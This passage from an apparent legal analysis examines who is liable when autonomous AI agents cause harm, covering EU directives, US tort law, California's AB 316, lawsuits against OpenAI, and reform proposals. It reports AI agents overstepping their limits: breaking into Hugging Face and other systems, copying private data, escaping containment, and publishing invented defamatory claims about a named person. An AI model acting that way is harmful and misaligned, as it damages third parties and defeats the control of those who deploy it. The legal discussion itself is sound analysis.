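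The European Union's new Product Liability Directive removes the doubt about software by making manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including AI systems. It also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It applies only to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so no victim of the summer's incidents can rely on it.

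The directive would not help the surveying company even later, because only natural persons can claim. A surveyor who worked alone and owned the business personally would still fail, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes and covers only destruction or corruption, not copying. A householder whose family photographs an agent deleted would have a much better chance.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to the company. It covered fault-based claims by any type of victim, including businesses. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies in the EU therefore still depend on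 each country's negligence law.

### Claims that require intention

Most of the torts that seem to fit a break-in were designed for people who know what they are doing. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue and counts the cost of investigating an intrusion towards their loss. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the Act if its agent acted by itself. The surveying company would first have to prove one of the Act's offences, so it would have the same difficulty proving intention as a prosecutor. The Act also rules out claims for negligently designed software.

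An older tort, trespass to chattels, covers deliberate interference with someone's belongings. In *Intel v Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected a claim against a former employee who had sent thousands of unwanted emails to Intel's staff, because the emails had not damaged or impaired the company's computers. An agent that quietly copies a file might not impair the victim's computer either, so a claim under this tort could fail for the same reason.

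Copyright may be the surveying company's best chance, since infringement does not generally require proof that the defendant meant to infringe. The survey's text and maps may be protected, although the flood measurements are not. The company would still have to show that a human or an organisation made the copy. *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* (Ritti, 2026) describes this as an open question after agents downloaded private code and data from Hugging Face.

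The attack on Scott Shambaugh may have been defamatory. In the United States, a private person normally must prove that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact and was at least negligent about its truth. The agent's speculation about Shambaugh's insecurity may count as opinion, but the details it invented could be false statements of fact. The operator had set the agent up to blog and did not review the post. Letting an agent publish unchecked claims about named people looks careless, particularly when the operator had told it to have strong opinions.

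The claim becomes much harder to win if a court regards Shambaugh as a public figure in the dispute. Shambaugh would then have to prove that the operator knew the post's statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and an operator who never read the post can deny knowing about them. This gives operators a perverse reason not to read what their agents publish.

A claim against the developer of the model behind the agent is less promising. ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters, but a Georgia court rejected his claim against OpenAI in 2025, partly because he had not shown that the company was negligent. A company that publishes AI text as its own may be easier to hold liable. Willison (2026), in *AI and Liability*, quotes Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI summaries. They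 argue that a company should answer for such errors as if it had hired human writers.

### California's AB 316

In tort, a free and deliberate act by another person can break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. A developer might argue that its agent's decision to break in had the same effect. Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

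The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The final text allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault, although business groups had worried that it would bar defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. A developer can still argue that nobody could have expected an agent to do such a thing, but not that the agent, rather than the developer, caused the harm.

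Legislators acted mainly as a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which the defence had succeeded. Its main example was Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay a passenger $812.02 for the chatbot's mistake about a discount. The passenger, however, was a customer relying on the airline's own website. In California, the surveying company would still have to prove a duty, a lack of care, causation and a loss that the courts compensate. AB 316 would help it with part of causation but not with recovering pure economic loss.

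### The lawsuits so far

Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company would not take legal action. No settlement with a victim appears to have been announced by early December 2026. Instead, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST relies on AB 316 and California's law against hacking, and bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to the incident. It is asking for an order forbidding further unauthorised access, but not for damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

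*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or "willful blindness". LASST has to make this kind of allegation because California's hacking law also requires knowledge. AB 316 cannot satisfy that requirement, since it only removes a defence.

California's lawsuit would not compensate Hugging Face either. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. Counting the 80 or so losses of control would bring it to about $200,000, and counting the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would bring it to $1.75 million. Since the state accuses OpenAI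 of misleading the public, the court might instead count the people misled, which could produce a far larger sum.

Individuals may be more likely than companies to bring claims. California alleges that some of the agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* mentions possible claims by customers whose data a breach exposes and by shareholders whose company loses value. People whose data was exposed could also sue the company that the agent broke into for failing to protect it, so that company may be both a victim and a defendant.

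### Proposals for reform

Proposals to change these rules differ in who would pay and in what the surveying company would have to prove.

| Proposal | Who would pay | What the company would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Objective standards | Those who designed, deployed or used the agent | The agent did something that would be wrongful if a person did it |
| Algorithmic corporation | A corporation run by AIs, from its own assets | The corporation's AIs committed the wrong |
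| Strict developer liability | The developer | The developer's model caused the loss |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer | Whatever the underlying law requires |
| No-fault compensation | A common fund | An agent caused the loss |

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin worry that companies could escape rules that depend on intention by using software that has none. They propose objective standards, which would either judge an AI's conduct by the standards of reasonable behaviour that already apply to people or presume that it intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The humans behind the AI would be held responsible. A reasonable person would not break into a server to get a flood survey, so the surveying company would have a good claim. Companies would also gain no legal advantage by replacing careful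 staff with software that takes less care.

This is fair to the victim, who suffers the same harm either way, but it is harder on a housing association that chose its agent carefully. It also leaves open how the association and the developer should divide the bill. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* raises the further problem that AI agents may think and act so differently from people that the comparison fails. The comparison seems easy enough for an ordinary break-in, but it would be more difficult for 700 agents sharing a message board.

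*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further and would treat whatever an agent does as the act of the company that deploys it. Where the law requires intention, a court would look for the AI's intention. The company's incentive is simple, because it would pay for everything and could not protect itself with paperwork. But courts would have to decide what models intend, and Anthropic's researchers could not always agree on what it means for a model to hold a belief. Ayres and Balkin's objective test avoids most of that dispute.

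Arbel and colleagues doubt that holding humans liable will be enough, because agents make countless decisions that no human reviews. Under their scheme, victims could sue the algorithmic corporation, and its AIs would take care to protect its money. This would deter only agents that value the corporation's money more than finishing their task. It could also be unfair to victims, because an owner who expects trouble has a reason to put very little money into the corporation, and £80,000 might be more than it has. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible when they could reasonably have averted the harm, but the surveying company would then have to prove fault again.

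Strict liability for developers would spare the company that task. A developer liable only for negligence has no financial reason to do more than take reasonable precautions, but one that pays for every loss also has a reason to run fewer risky tests. Strict liability also seems fair, since the developer expects to profit from the model and the surveying company does not. It is less fair when an operator has removed the safeguards, unless the developer can recover part of the money from that operator. Herbosch points out that much of AI's benefit may go to people other than its developers. If developers paid for all the harm but earned only part of the benefit, they might hold back useful products. They might also cut back on safety tests, because those tests caused many of the incidents in 2026.

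The case for strict liability is strongest when a laboratory runs its own agents, because it controls the model, the task and the containment, and nobody else could have prevented the harm. When customers run the agents, victims need a rule that makes operators liable as well. Under either rule, legislators would have to state expressly that victims can recover the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion. Otherwise, the surveying company could prove fault and still receive no compensation.

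Compulsory insurance would ensure that a liable defendant could pay, as it does for motorists, but it would not make anyone liable. Insurers could also reward careful laboratories with lower premiums, but they would need to know how often agents break in, and the estimates so far depend heavily on what one counts. If insurers can't tell laboratories apart, careful ones will subsidise careless ones. A flaw in one popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once, the kind of risk insurers find hardest to cover.

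ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) considers no-fault compensation, along with legal protection for companies that accept outside audits and disclose more about their systems. Such protection would encourage openness, but it would be unfair to strangers, who would lose their right to sue without agreeing to it. Combining it with a compensation fund would be fairer. British motor insurers already pay for a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. A similar fund for AI agents could pay the surveying company even if nobody found out who was running the agent.
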